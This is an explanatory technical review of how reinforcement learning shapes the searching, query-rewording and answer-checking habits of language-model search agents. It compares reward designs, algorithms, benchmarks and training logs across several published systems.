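# Search and verification behaviors that emerge when research agents are trained by reinforcement learning

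## How a search agent is trained and what can be observed

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by alternating between reasoning, sending queries to a search engine and reading the results, until it gives a final answer. Since early 2025, reinforcement learning has been a common way to train one. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each final answer against a reference, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Although nobody writes out the steps in between, the trained models show habits, such as searching more or less often, rewording failed queries, and sometimes looking for a second source or giving up. Researchers want to know which of these habits the training produces, and whether they explain the higher scores. Most of the evidence they can inspect comes from small open models.

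### One trajectory, step by step

To answer the question "What is the nationality of the director of film X?", the agent first writes some brief reasoning, called a *thought*, that it needs to know who directed the film. It then writes a query, such as "film X director", between two markers that signal a search. At the closing marker, the program running the model pauses generation, sends the query to the search engine and pastes the top results into the text. Each such query is a *search call*, and each round of model output followed by results is a *turn*. The results show that Y directed the film, so the agent writes that it now needs Y's nationality and searches for "Y nationality". This query could not have been written in advance because Y's name came from the first results. The new results give the nationality, and the agent writes it between a pair of answer markers and stops. The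 full record, from first thought to final answer, is a *trajectory*. A trajectory sampled for training is also called a *rollout*.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example, in which the question asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The trained model, which has 7 billion parameters (7B), searched for the fragrance, read that it was Britney Spears's, searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It then sent a third query, about McComb's location, before answering. A version trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

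The prompt tells the model to reason whenever new information arrives, explains how to mark a query and an answer, and allows any number of searches, although the program ends the trajectory after four actions. Researchers call the resulting behavior *emergent* because no worked example shows the model when to search, what to do with useless results, or when to check an answer it has already found. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used no supervised data on reasoning steps and attributes the self-correction it reports to reinforcement learning.

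A behavior that "emerges" is one that no demonstration taught during this stage of training, but the *base model*, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, may already have had the habit, since it learned from a great deal of text in which people look things up and double-check them. Some training setups also encourage the behavior directly. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) begins with a stage that gives a reward of 0.5 to any attempt containing at least one search call, whether or not the answer is right, so the searching itself hardly emerged unprompted there. In Search-R1, whenever the model produces neither a valid query nor an answer, the program inserts the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." A count of reflective phrases in the raw trajectories would therefore include some that the model never wrote.

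### The training objective

In simplified notation, training in Search-R1 looks for the weights $\theta$ that make this quantity, which Jin and colleagues spell out more fully, as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a question from the training set, $y$ is the trajectory that the model and search engine produce together, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, called the policy. The first term is the average reward $r$ over questions and attempts. The second term penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

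The penalty's weight, $\beta$, is usually small. Search-R1 sets it to 0.001. Song and colleagues set it to zero for one of their two models and to 0.0001 for the other, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on tool use in mathematics, omits the penalty. In runs like these, the penalty does little to keep a model close to its original search habits.

Search-R1 uses an *outcome reward*, which is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The reward does not directly score the number of queries, their wording or any comparison of sources, so training changes these behaviors only to the extent that they help produce correct answers or happen to accompany them.

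Search complicates training because part of each trajectory is text that the search engine returned. A standard training loss would treat this text as the model's own output and reward or punish the model for it. The four systems of early 2025 described below therefore *mask* the retrieved text. The model still reads it, but the loss counts only the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model generated. Jin and colleagues tested the effect of masking by leaving it out. Averaged over seven question sets, their 7B model answered 43.1% of questions correctly with the mask and 34.3% without it. Their 3B model averaged 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it, although it did slightly better without the mask on two of the seven sets. Masking also helps researchers study behavior, because the reward acts directly only on the model's thoughts, queries and answers.

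### PPO and GRPO

The objective defines what to maximize but not how. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older of the two main algorithms, trains a second network, the critic, alongside the model. The critic estimates from a partial trajectory how much reward to expect by the end. The *advantage* is the difference between what happened and the critic's estimate. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. PPO also limits the size of each update. Once the ratio of a token's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones has moved more than a set distance from 1 (0.2 in Search-R1) in the favored direction, there is no further gain from moving it. Because the critic's estimate changes over the trajectory, PPO can in principle give a lucky query more credit than the routine text that follows it.

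Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the critic. It samples a group of attempts at the same question and uses their average reward as the yardstick. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. Every token the model wrote in attempt $i$ receives this same number, the pointless queries along with the decisive ones. Since the advantage depends entirely on how an attempt compares with its peers, practitioners tend to sample more attempts per question than PPO needs, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Chen and colleagues sample five.

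The choice of algorithm affects the result. In Search-R1, GRPO learned faster but its reward eventually collapsed, while PPO stayed stable. The 7B model without instruction tuning averaged 43.1% under PPO and 35.0% under GRPO, a larger gap than Jin and colleagues suggest when they call the final performance comparable. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for correct formatting and got 43.4% under PPO and 42.0% under GRPO, so the gap does not appear to be a fixed property of the algorithms.

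### Eight attempts at one question

A reward with no term for searching can still make an agent search more. Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts at one question. Four search, and three of those are correct. The other four answer from memory, and one is correct. The four correct attempts get a reward of 1 and the four wrong ones get 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has −1.

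The attempts that searched add up to 3 − 1 = +2, and the attempts from memory add up to 1 − 3 = −2. GRPO averages over the tokens within each attempt, so long attempts do not outweigh short ones, and these sums are a fair guide to the direction of the update. The updated model will be more likely to search on questions like this one.

If search doesn't help and one answer in four is correct in each group, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. A correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. The advantages in each group sum to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero up to rounding. Training no longer favors searching, even though the reward function is unchanged.

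With two groups of equal size $n$, the sum for the searching attempts works out to $n(p_s-p_m)/2\sigma$, where $p_s$ and $p_m$ are the success rates with search and from memory and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the rewards. The sign depends only on the gap between the two rates. So whether training encourages search depends on how good the search engine is, how much the model already remembers, and which questions it practises on. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the question teaches nothing. (The standard deviation is then zero too. Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it, as in the version of GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).)

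In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked the base model each candidate training question ten times without search and dropped any that it got right even once, so that the model could not collect rewards from memory.

### Question sets and scoring

The same ten question sets recur throughout this research. A single-step question needs one fact, while a multi-step (or "multi-hop") question needs several, each of which may depend on the one before.

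| Set | Kind | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| NQ (Natural Questions) | single-step | real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia |
| TriviaQA | single-step | trivia questions from quiz enthusiasts |
| PopQA | single-step | questions about people and things, many of them obscure |
| SimpleQA | single-step | short factual questions with one undisputed answer |
| HotpotQA | multi-step | crowd-written questions that combine Wikipedia articles |
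| 2WikiMultiHopQA | multi-step | questions built from Wikipedia and the Wikidata database |
| MuSiQue | multi-step | chains of single-step questions, two to four links long |
| Bamboogle | multi-step | 125 hand-written two-step questions that a popular search engine could not answer |
| BrowseComp | hard browsing | questions whose answers are easy to confirm and very hard to find |
| BrowseComp-Plus | hard browsing | BrowseComp questions with a fixed document collection in place of the live web |

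BrowseComp-Plus includes *gold documents*, which human annotators judged sufficient to derive the correct answer, so a researcher can check whether an agent found them. Bamboogle is so small that one question changes the score by 0.8 points.

There are three main ways to score an answer. *Exact match* gives 1 if the answer is the same string as the reference, usually after minor clean-up, and 0 otherwise. For the Curious question, "McComb" would score 0 against "McComb, Mississippi". *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. It is twice the number of words in common, divided by the total number of words in the answer and the reference. "McComb" scores 2 × 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.67, and "McComb, Mississippi, United States" scores the same. In *model-judged* scoring, a second language model reads the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect.

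Exact match, F1 and model-judge scores are not interchangeable. When Chen and colleagues scored the same HotpotQA answers two ways, their instruction-tuned 7B model got 43.5% by exact match and 63.6% by a model judge. That 20-point difference is larger than the gains reported for many training methods. The choice of metric can also change rankings. On NQ, DeepResearcher scores lower than Search-R1 by F1 but higher by model judgment.

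### From 2021 to the early 2025 systems

Search agents were trained by reinforcement learning before anyone tried this with a modern chat model. *Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents* (Adolphs, Boerschinger and colleagues, 2021) used the phrase "learning to search" for the problem of generating a follow-up query from earlier queries and their results. It describes two agents that searched Wikipedia. One learned to imitate synthetic search sessions constructed with the help of the known answers. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each step that improved the retrieved documents. Both could add words to a query, require or exclude terms, or give a term extra weight. The reinforcement learning agent came to use only one of these options, doubling the weight of a term, and never found a more varied policy that did better. It had an answer among the top five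 passages for 60.0% of questions, compared with 66.6% for the imitation agent.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. They collected about 6,000 human demonstrations of how to use it because, they held, a pretrained model would not know the commands. They also gathered about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers, and used most of them to train a reward model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Reinforcement learning (PPO) against that reward model gave a modest improvement, with human raters preferring the result to the purely imitative model 58% of the time. Sampling 64 answers from the imitative model and keeping the one the reward model ranked highest did better, at 68%, and the team left reinforcement learning out of its main systems.

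The main change by 2025 was the starting point. Newer models could follow a written description of the search format, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had shown how much outcome rewards alone could improve performance in mathematics and code. Four groups then applied the same method to search within a short time of one another, and none used human demonstrations of searching.

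| System | Team | Starting models | Algorithm | What answered the queries | Answer score used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B to 14B | PPO, also GRPO | local copy of Wikipedia | exact match |
| R1-Searcher | Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforce++, also without a critic | local copy of Wikipedia | F1, in the second stage |
| ReSearch | Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | GRPO | local copy of Wikipedia | F1 |
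| DeepResearcher | Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | live web | F1 |

All four start from small or mid-sized open models, and three of them practised searching a fixed copy of an encyclopedia. OpenAI has acknowledged using reinforcement learning for its commercial Deep Research product, but Zheng and colleagues complained in 2025 that it had not disclosed the method. A finding about Qwen2.5-7B may or may not hold for commercial research agents.

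### What each kind of evidence can show

A calculation like the eight-attempt one shows which direction a reward pushes the model, but not how large the effect is. It also doesn't cover behaviors the model never tries, since training can only reinforce what appears in the samples. Training logs supply some of the missing information by recording how many search calls, turns and words the model produces as training goes on. A rising curve is good evidence that the model searched more, but poor evidence that the extra searches were useful.

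That requires reading the trajectories. A case study, like the one about the fragrance, shows that a behavior can occur but not how often, and it gives no reason to credit training for the behavior unless the researchers also print what the base model did with the same question. Labelled trajectories are better evidence of both frequency and the effect of training when they cover enough attempts from before and after training. If the gold documents are marked, readers can also tell whether the agent never retrieved the evidence or retrieved it and still answered wrong, two failures that look identical in the final score.

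Controlled experiments change one ingredient, such as the reward, the base model, the search engine or the number of turns allowed, and hold the rest fixed. They give the best evidence about causes, but only for the models and settings that a team was able to run. Transfer tests move a trained agent to a new search engine, tool or subject to see whether its habits depend on the environment it was trained in.

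Two other kinds of test help interpret the scores. Repeated-sampling tests compare the base model and the trained model on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a question is correct. If the base model catches up when k is large, training has made the model more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer, but has added few new ones. Shortcut probes remove something, such as the search results, and measure how much of the score remains. If an agent keeps most of its score without useful search results, it did not need to search for the questions it still answers correctly.

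## What the reward pays for, and experiments that change it

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so making a search call does not directly change the reward. This alone lets us predict how training should change several habits, including how long an agent searches and whether it checks an answer before giving it. Researchers have tested some of these predictions by adding bonuses for correct formatting or useful search results, or by penalizing each call. They worked almost entirely with open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

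### When another query pays

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the agent answers correctly if it stops after $k$ search calls. When calls are free, the expected reward is simply $p_k$, and one more query is worth sending whenever it raises that probability, however slightly. If each call costs $c$, one more query pays only when

$$p_{k+1}-p_k>c$$

and the agent does best to stop once the gain falls below $c$. (This assumes that the gains shrink from call to call. A query that adds nothing by itself can still pay if a later query depends on it.)

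Suppose the probability of a correct answer is 0.30 from memory and rises to 0.50, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.65 with successive search calls. The gains are then 0.20, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. If the reward has no penalty for calls, the agent should make all four. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, it should stop after two, which saves two calls but lowers accuracy by five percentage points. Without a penalty, it's also worth searching on a question the model almost certainly knows, as long as the results occasionally help. Since admitting that the evidence is missing scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, guessing never scores lower than admitting it.

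If training reaches this ideal policy at all, it does so through a crude signal, because GRPO reinforces the useless queries in a correct trajectory as strongly as the useful ones. But useless queries also appear in wrong trajectories, where the update makes them less likely. If they have no bearing on the answer, the two effects should roughly cancel over many samples, so wasteful queries should persist without becoming more frequent. A limit on the number of actions discourages them somewhat, because a repeated query uses up a turn that a better one could have had.

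### When checking pays

Cross-checking, meaning a search for further evidence after the agent already has a candidate answer, can repair a wrong answer but can also talk the agent out of a right one. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the candidate is right with probability 0.7, and checking repairs 30% of wrong candidates and overturns 5% of right ones. The final answer is then right with probability

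$$0.7+0.3\times0.30-0.7\times0.05=0.755$$

so an outcome reward encourages checking. If checking overturns 15% of right candidates instead, the result is 0.7 + 0.09 − 0.105 = 0.685, and training punishes it.

More generally, if $p$ is the probability that the candidate is right, $f$ the share of wrong candidates that checking repairs and $b$ the share of right ones it overturns, checking changes accuracy by $(1-p)f-pb$. Checking therefore helps only when $p<f/(f+b)$, which is about 0.86 for $f=0.30$ and $b=0.05$. The check that helped an agent whose candidates were right 70% of the time would lower the accuracy of one at 90% to 88.5%. An agent could therefore learn to check less as its first answers improve, even if it checks as well as before. A penalty of 0.05 per call would also remove nearly all the incentive to check in the first example, where the gain was only 0.055.

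A reader may want a second source even when it leaves the answer unchanged. An outcome reward gives the agent nothing for that.

### A bonus for correct format

The simplest addition to the outcome reward is a bonus for putting thoughts, queries and the answer between the right markers. Search needs these markers because the program cannot run a query it does not recognize. In their empirical study, Jin and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer in the correct format, $1-\lambda_f$ for a correct answer in the wrong format, $\lambda_f$ for a wrong answer in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. Their format check also requires a thought before every query and before the answer, so the bonus directly rewards this behavior.

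The experiment compared Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, trained with and without the bonus. The table gives the average exact-match score over seven question sets.

| Model | Algorithm | Raw model, without → with bonus | Instruction-tuned model, without → with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | PPO | 30.3% → 38.9% | 32.5% → 33.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 31.2% → 38.2% | 33.6% → 31.9% |
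| 7B | PPO | 43.1% → 43.4% | 38.5% → 37.0% |
| 7B | GRPO | 35.0% → 42.0% | 39.6% → 37.8% |
| 14B | PPO | 47.9% → 45.9% | 43.3% → 45.6% |
| 14B | GRPO | 46.2% → 49.1% | 44.6% → 47.1% |

Jin and colleagues write that the bonus "consistently" improves performance, but the average falls in four of the twelve comparisons. The raw models gain about 4 points on average and the instruction-tuned ones about 0.1, which fits their explanation that raw models start out worse at following the search format. The comparison also favors the bonus, because they tried four values of $\lambda_f$ for each model size and kept the best.

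The raw 3B model trained with PPO had the largest gain, which came mostly from multi-step questions. Its score rose from 8.8% to 32.3% on Bamboogle, but only from 40.6% to 42.8% on the single-step NQ questions. Perhaps the outcome reward had taught the model to complete one search but not a chain of them.

Too large a format bonus hurts because it can reward format more than correctness. With $\lambda_f=0.6$, one of the values tested, a wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.6, more than the 0.4 for a correct answer in the wrong format.

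### A bonus for finding the evidence

Correct format is necessary for searching well, but not sufficient. Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding the search results themselves, adding 0.1 whenever the reference answer appeared in the retrieved passages. Under PPO, the average score fell from 38.9% to 34.0% for the raw 3B model and from 43.4% to 41.9% for the raw 7B model. Under GRPO, it changed little, from 38.2% to 38.5% for the 3B model and from 42.0% to 41.0% for the 7B model. Larger bonuses gave worse results. They argue that a query that finds relevant text already tends to lead to a correct answer, which earns the reward, and conclude that the outcome reward is enough to teach effective queries.

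The conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, because the failure of this one bonus does not show that every reward for retrieval would fail. The bonus applies only when the final answer is wrong, so a successful search followed by a correct answer receives nothing extra. This narrows the reward gap between correct and wrong answers. At the largest bonus tried, 0.5, a 7B agent that found the evidence but still answered wrong would receive 0.9, against 1 for a correct answer.

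In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion by examining the searches themselves. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and an exact-match reward, then counted trajectories that had no search, repeated a query, or included an invalid search (a malformed or empty query). The 3B agent had at least one of these faults in 23.36% of its trajectories. In those trajectories, the retrieved text contained the answer 43% of the time, compared with 64% in the rest.

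That difference overstates the harm. A trajectory without a search cannot retrieve anything, so part of the gap follows from the definition, and agents may repeat queries mostly on questions that were hard anyway. The exact-match figures are also doubtful. Wang and colleagues give 19.8% for faulty trajectories and 52.0% for the others, which would average to about 44.5% for the whole agent, but they report 36.0%. Even among the trajectories that never retrieved the answer, two thirds had none of the listed faults, and for the 7B agent the share was four fifths. Since the count covers only the agent after training, it does not show whether training created the faults or left existing ones unchanged.

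Their remedy splits training in two. In a search stage, the agent earns 1 if the answer appears anywhere in the text it retrieved, whatever it finally answers. In the next stage it earns the usual outcome reward. The results for the 3B model were:

| Training | Trajectories with a fault | Answer appears in retrieved text | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 23.36% | 59.50% | 36.00% |
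| After the search stage | 14.60% | 62.55% | 29.2% |
| After both stages | 6.96% | 64.50% | 40.33% |

The second drop in faults, from 14.60% to 6.96%, happened while the agent was training on the outcome reward alone. This training started from a model that already searched better than the ordinary model. When training with the same kind of reward started from the ordinary model, nearly a quarter of trajectories still had faults. The outcome reward can therefore reduce search faults, but how far seems to depend on the starting model.

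Average accuracy across the seven question sets, weighted equally, rose modestly, from 33.6% to 36.3% for the 3B model and from 39.6% to 41.8% for the 7B model. Wang and colleagues also tried a single stage that gave half the reward for retrieving the answer and half for stating it. With this reward, the 3B model averaged 35.0%, which is 1.4 points above its outcome-only score. Unlike the bonus that failed for Jin and colleagues, this reward also credits retrieval in successful attempts. The 1.4-point difference is slim evidence, but it suggests that the form of the reward is one reason for the disagreement.

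Two further results show the danger of rewarding search directly. When the search stage ran past about 50 steps, exact match dropped abruptly even though the agent kept retrieving the answer more often, because nothing in the reward required it to use what it found. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.2 during the search stage for any trajectory with a fault such as a duplicate or invalid query. The fault rate after that stage was 5.09%, compared with 14.60% without the penalty, but the final average was also lower, at 34.7% against 36.3%. The penalized agent found the answer less often during training, so a low count of duplicate queries is a poor measure of how well an agent searches.

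### A charge for each call

If a reward with no penalty for searching encourages an agent to search wherever it might help, the agent should search even when it knows the answer. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. The published 7B Search-R1 model searched on every question in the usual seven question sets, although it answered 27.6% of them correctly in a separate attempt from memory. The paper calls this overuse, and it is overuse for anyone who pays for search calls or worries about malicious web pages, but the reward that trained the model did not penalize the extra searches.

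Not every agent develops this habit. Lin and colleagues also trained a 3B agent with the Search-R1 method, and it too searched on practically every question. Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model with the same algorithm, but some of their agent's trajectories contained no search, which they counted as a fault. The training questions differed, which may be enough to explain the difference in behavior.

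Lin and colleagues then tested a penalty for searching, in which a correct answer received a reward of 1 minus 0.05 per search call and a wrong answer received 0. The 3B Qwen agent searched less, but its average exact match fell from 38.1% to 33.2%. Average exact match for a Llama agent of the same size fell from 40.7% to 36.2%.

The drop is larger than the stopping rule predicts. The agents could make at most three calls, so searching never reduced the reward for a correct answer below 0.85. An ideal agent would skip the search only where memory was at least 85% as reliable as searching. It would lose 13% of its correct answers, as the Qwen agent did, only if nearly all the questions took three searches and it could answer them almost as well from memory. That seems unlikely here, because the Qwen agent was right only 36.1% of the time when it answered without searching. It would have missed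 some of those questions even with a search, but it seems to have skipped many calls that would have raised its expected reward despite the penalty.

One explanation is how GRPO normalizes rewards. If four attempts at an easy question are all correct, and two of them use a search, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.975 and a standard deviation of 0.025. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the attempts without a search an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same values that right and wrong answers received in the earlier example with eight attempts. On any question that every attempt gets right, a penalty of 0.05 therefore has as much effect as correctness does on other questions, and a reluctance to search learned on easy questions may spread to hard ones.

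AdaSearch teaches a model when to search without penalizing each search call. It first trains one model to answer questions in two modes, from memory and with search. In both modes, it rewards only correct answers. The trained model then attempts each training question from memory several times, and the question is labeled answerable from memory if at least half of those attempts contain the right answer. In the final stage, the model writes out its reasoning, predicts the label, and earns a reward if the prediction is correct. When answering a new question, it makes this prediction first and then uses the matching mode.

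The resulting 3B agents made 34% to 38% fewer search calls than their Search-R1 counterparts. The Qwen agent scored 36.0% and the Llama agent 39.0%, about two points below the agents that always searched and about three above those penalized for each call. The method is far from reliable: the Qwen agent was right on only 45.1% of the questions it chose to answer from memory. It also governs only whether the agent searches at all. Once the agent chooses to search, the reward doesn't penalize additional queries, though the program limits their number.

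Gao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *VideoSearcher*, try to price the later queries as well. Their agent answers questions about videos by picking out frames, zooming in on details and searching the web with text or images. After a cold start on 3,811 example trajectories, it trains on two separate scores, one for the answer and one for the use of tools. The tool score works as follows:

- Only trajectories with a correct answer receive it, and the training procedure compares them only with other correct attempts at the same question.
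- The first few distinct, successful searches of each type raise the score, and further ones lower it.
- A failed, empty or duplicate search neither raises nor lowers the score.

Because only correct attempts are compared, the agent earns no tool reward for searching a lot and then answering wrongly. The tool score also has a weight of 0.15, against 1 for the answer, so it cannot outweigh correctness as a per-call penalty can under ordinary GRPO. Oddly, the treatment of duplicates means that another new query lowers the tool score, but a repeated one does not, once the agent has made enough distinct searches. Gao and colleagues report that the trained agent beats earlier open-source ones, but the agents differ in tools and training data as well as reward.

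### A reward for a useful second look

All of these rewards treat checking like any other call. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) targets checking directly with a method called SARL. After the agent answers, the same model rereads the whole trajectory in a fresh context. It lists the facts the question requires, examines whether the agent tried to establish each one, and labels the search complete or incomplete. If the label is "incomplete", the agent receives the assessment as feedback and continues searching. The assessment happens only during training, so the agent searches and answers without it in use.

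SARL's reward depends on how the answer changes. The agent earns 1 for correcting a wrong answer or keeping a right one, so it has no reason to begin with a deliberate mistake. It loses 0.1 for leaving a wrong answer wrong and 2 for overturning a right one. SARL adds half of this amount to the outcome reward, which shrinks by a fifth for every assessment after the first. In the checking example, an outcome reward treats repairing an answer and ruining one as equal and opposite, but SARL penalizes ruining one much more heavily.

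Lee and colleagues used SARL to train Qwen2.5-7B, and trained several competing methods on the same 45,000 questions, with up to 32 turns per trajectory. During SARL's training, the number of distinct queries per question rose to an average of more than six. The agent also retrieved a growing share of the relevant documents, so the new queries were not just rewordings that returned the same pages. On HotpotQA, the trained agent made 7.94 searches per question, and a model judge marked 61.4% of its answers correct. Search-R1, retrained under the same conditions, made 3.24 searches per question and scored 48.4%.

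This counts against the claim that an outcome reward suffices. Neither agent was penalized for searching, so if the extra searches raised accuracy, the plain outcome reward favored them too, yet Search-R1 did not learn to make them. Some of the gain may come from extra computing time, since SARL took 2.3 times as long to train. More searches also don't guarantee a better score. On MuSiQue, ReSeek, a competing method in which the agent writes a judgment of its progress at every turn, made 16.01 searches per question and scored 15.7%, while SARL made 9.16 and scored 27.2%. That comparison favors SARL, though, because ReSeek's training had become unstable with such long trajectories.

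A control experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Lee and colleagues replaced the model's assessments with random verdicts of "complete" or "incomplete" and kept everything else the same. After 100 training steps, accuracy was 45.7% with real assessments and 44.3% with random ones. By the end of training, it was 55.5% with real assessments and 41.2% with random ones. The content of the assessments therefore mattered, not just the opportunity to keep searching. The weight of the assessment reward also mattered. When it was 0.2 instead of 0.5, accuracy peaked at 55.5% and then fell to 42.6%.

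It is less certain that the model judges its own searches well. Before any SARL training, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 73.2% of a set of failed trajectories as incomplete, which Lee and colleagues take as proof that the ability already exists. But because every trajectory had failed, a model that always wrote "incomplete" would have scored 100%. The test also can't show how often the model would reject a sound answer, which matters just as much to whether checking helps. After training, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read a sample of trajectories and judge whether the agent recognized what it had found and what was still missing. SARL's agent failed at one or both in 51% of cases, compared with 65% to 76% for its competitors.

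## Training logs: how search calls and turns change over time

Each training update, or *step*, uses a fresh batch of trajectories, and the log records how much the model searched and wrote in them. Some published curves rise throughout, some dip before rising, and others peak and then settle lower. In one case, the main change is in the kinds of commands the agent uses.

Search-R1, ReSearch and DeepResearcher all include curves of this sort. Two newer projects cover longer tasks and other tools. *SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to answer scientific questions from a local database of about 12 million paper records. *CODESCOUT* (Sutawika, Soni and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to read a report of a software problem and search the code for the places that need changing.

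| System | Model | Trained on | Steps | What the log counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B, raw | NQ, HotpotQA | over 100 | valid searches; length including retrieved text |
| ReSearch | Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | MuSiQue | about 156 | searches; length without retrieved text |
| DeepResearcher | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | NQ, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA | over 34 | tool calls by question difficulty; length |
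| SciLENS | Qwen3-30B | questions built from citation links | 1,200 | all tool calls |
| CodeScout | Qwen3, 4B and 14B | software issues | 200 and 300 | share of each command |

### Calls, turns and length

The number of calls per turn can rise while the number of turns falls. *CUA-Gym* (2026) reports that training computer-use agents raised calls per turn from about 1 to between 1.4 and 1.9 and made trajectories 33% to 45% shorter, with no loss of performance. If an agent went from 1 call per turn to 1.65 and took 40% fewer turns, it would make 0.6 × 1.65, or 0.99, times as many calls as before. Counting only turns would make it look as if the agent had cut its work by almost half, when it had mostly made the same calls in fewer turns.

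Response length is even harder to interpret. Search-R1 includes the three passages retrieved by each search in its count, so a longer response may just contain more searches. ReSearch excludes retrieved text, so its length curve measures how much the model wrote.

Tool calls also include actions other than searches. DeepResearcher can open web pages, and SciLENS can follow citations and draw charts. After training, retrieval tools accounted for 86% of SciLENS's calls on a test of scientific facts and 61% on a test that asks for an overview of a field.

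### Steady growth

In ReSearch, the average number of searches grew throughout training for all four models, the raw and instruction-tuned versions at 7B and 32B. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models gradually learned to search repeatedly on complex questions. The reward, however, rose sharply in the first 20 of about 156 steps (two passes over 19,938 questions, at 256 per step) and more slowly after that. A wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.1, so some of the early jump may reflect better formatting rather than better searching.

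DeepResearcher's log is more informative because it separates questions by the number of reasoning steps they require. At each training step, Zheng and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each of 256 questions and allowed up to ten tool calls per attempt. Over training, F1 rose from 0.375 to about 0.55, and the number of tool calls rose for all four groups of questions. After training step 34, when the agent had made about 139,000 attempts at some 8,700 questions, the number of calls kept rising only for questions requiring four reasoning steps.

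The split rules out the explanation that later batches contained harder questions. It also fits the idea that hard questions become solvable later in training than easy ones. Early in training, few attempts at a four-step question succeed, so there is little for the algorithm to reinforce. Once some of the longer attempts succeed, they receive more reward than the short ones, and training reinforces them. To test this, researchers would need the success rate for each number of search calls at several points in training.

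Response length in DeepResearcher kept rising at all four levels, which Zheng and colleagues link to double-checking, refinement and planning. Responses would also get longer if the agent just wrote one more thought for every extra call, so we can't tell from length alone which explanation is right.

*PyVision-RL* (2026), on agents that use tools to examine images and video, proposes another cause of growth in tool calls. The number of calls rose as the share of correct attempts with a negative advantage fell, and the paper suggests that training was penalizing correct attempts that used relatively few calls. This cannot happen with a plain 0-or-1 outcome reward, because a correct attempt never scores below its group's average. The reward must also score some correct attempts higher than others, for example by adding a bonus for tool use. The evidence is only a correlation between two quantities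 that both changed during training.

Growth in tool calls also depends on where the model starts. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one tool call per question. A model first trained with rewards for tool use still made three to five calls per question after a second stage that gave no bonus for them.

Limits on trajectories can affect how their length changes during training. *WebExplorer* (2025) describes an 8B web agent whose developers raised its context limit, the amount of text it can hold, in stages during reinforcement learning. If its trajectories grew longer, the higher limit could be part of the reason. Search-R1's response length eventually leveled off, but the program ended every trajectory after four actions, so the plateau may reflect that limit more than the number of searches the questions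 needed.

### A dip before the growth

In Search-R1, response length fell sharply over the first 100 steps while the reward rose slightly, and then both rose substantially. Jin and colleagues attribute the drop to the base model learning to omit filler and adapt to the task, and the later rise to frequent searches, which add retrieved text. The number of valid searches rose over training, so the early drop in length doesn't show that the agent stopped searching at first.

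ReSearch's 32B models show a similar dip over the first 20 steps, and length rises again after about step 60. Chen and colleagues suggest a different explanation: the larger models knew more to begin with and wrote long answers from memory until the reward pushed them towards searching. They describe no such dip for their 7B models. But greater knowledge cannot fully explain the dip, because Search-R1's occurred in a 7B model. Both explanations are plausible, and a reader could check them by comparing trajectories from before and after the dip, but not from the curves alone.

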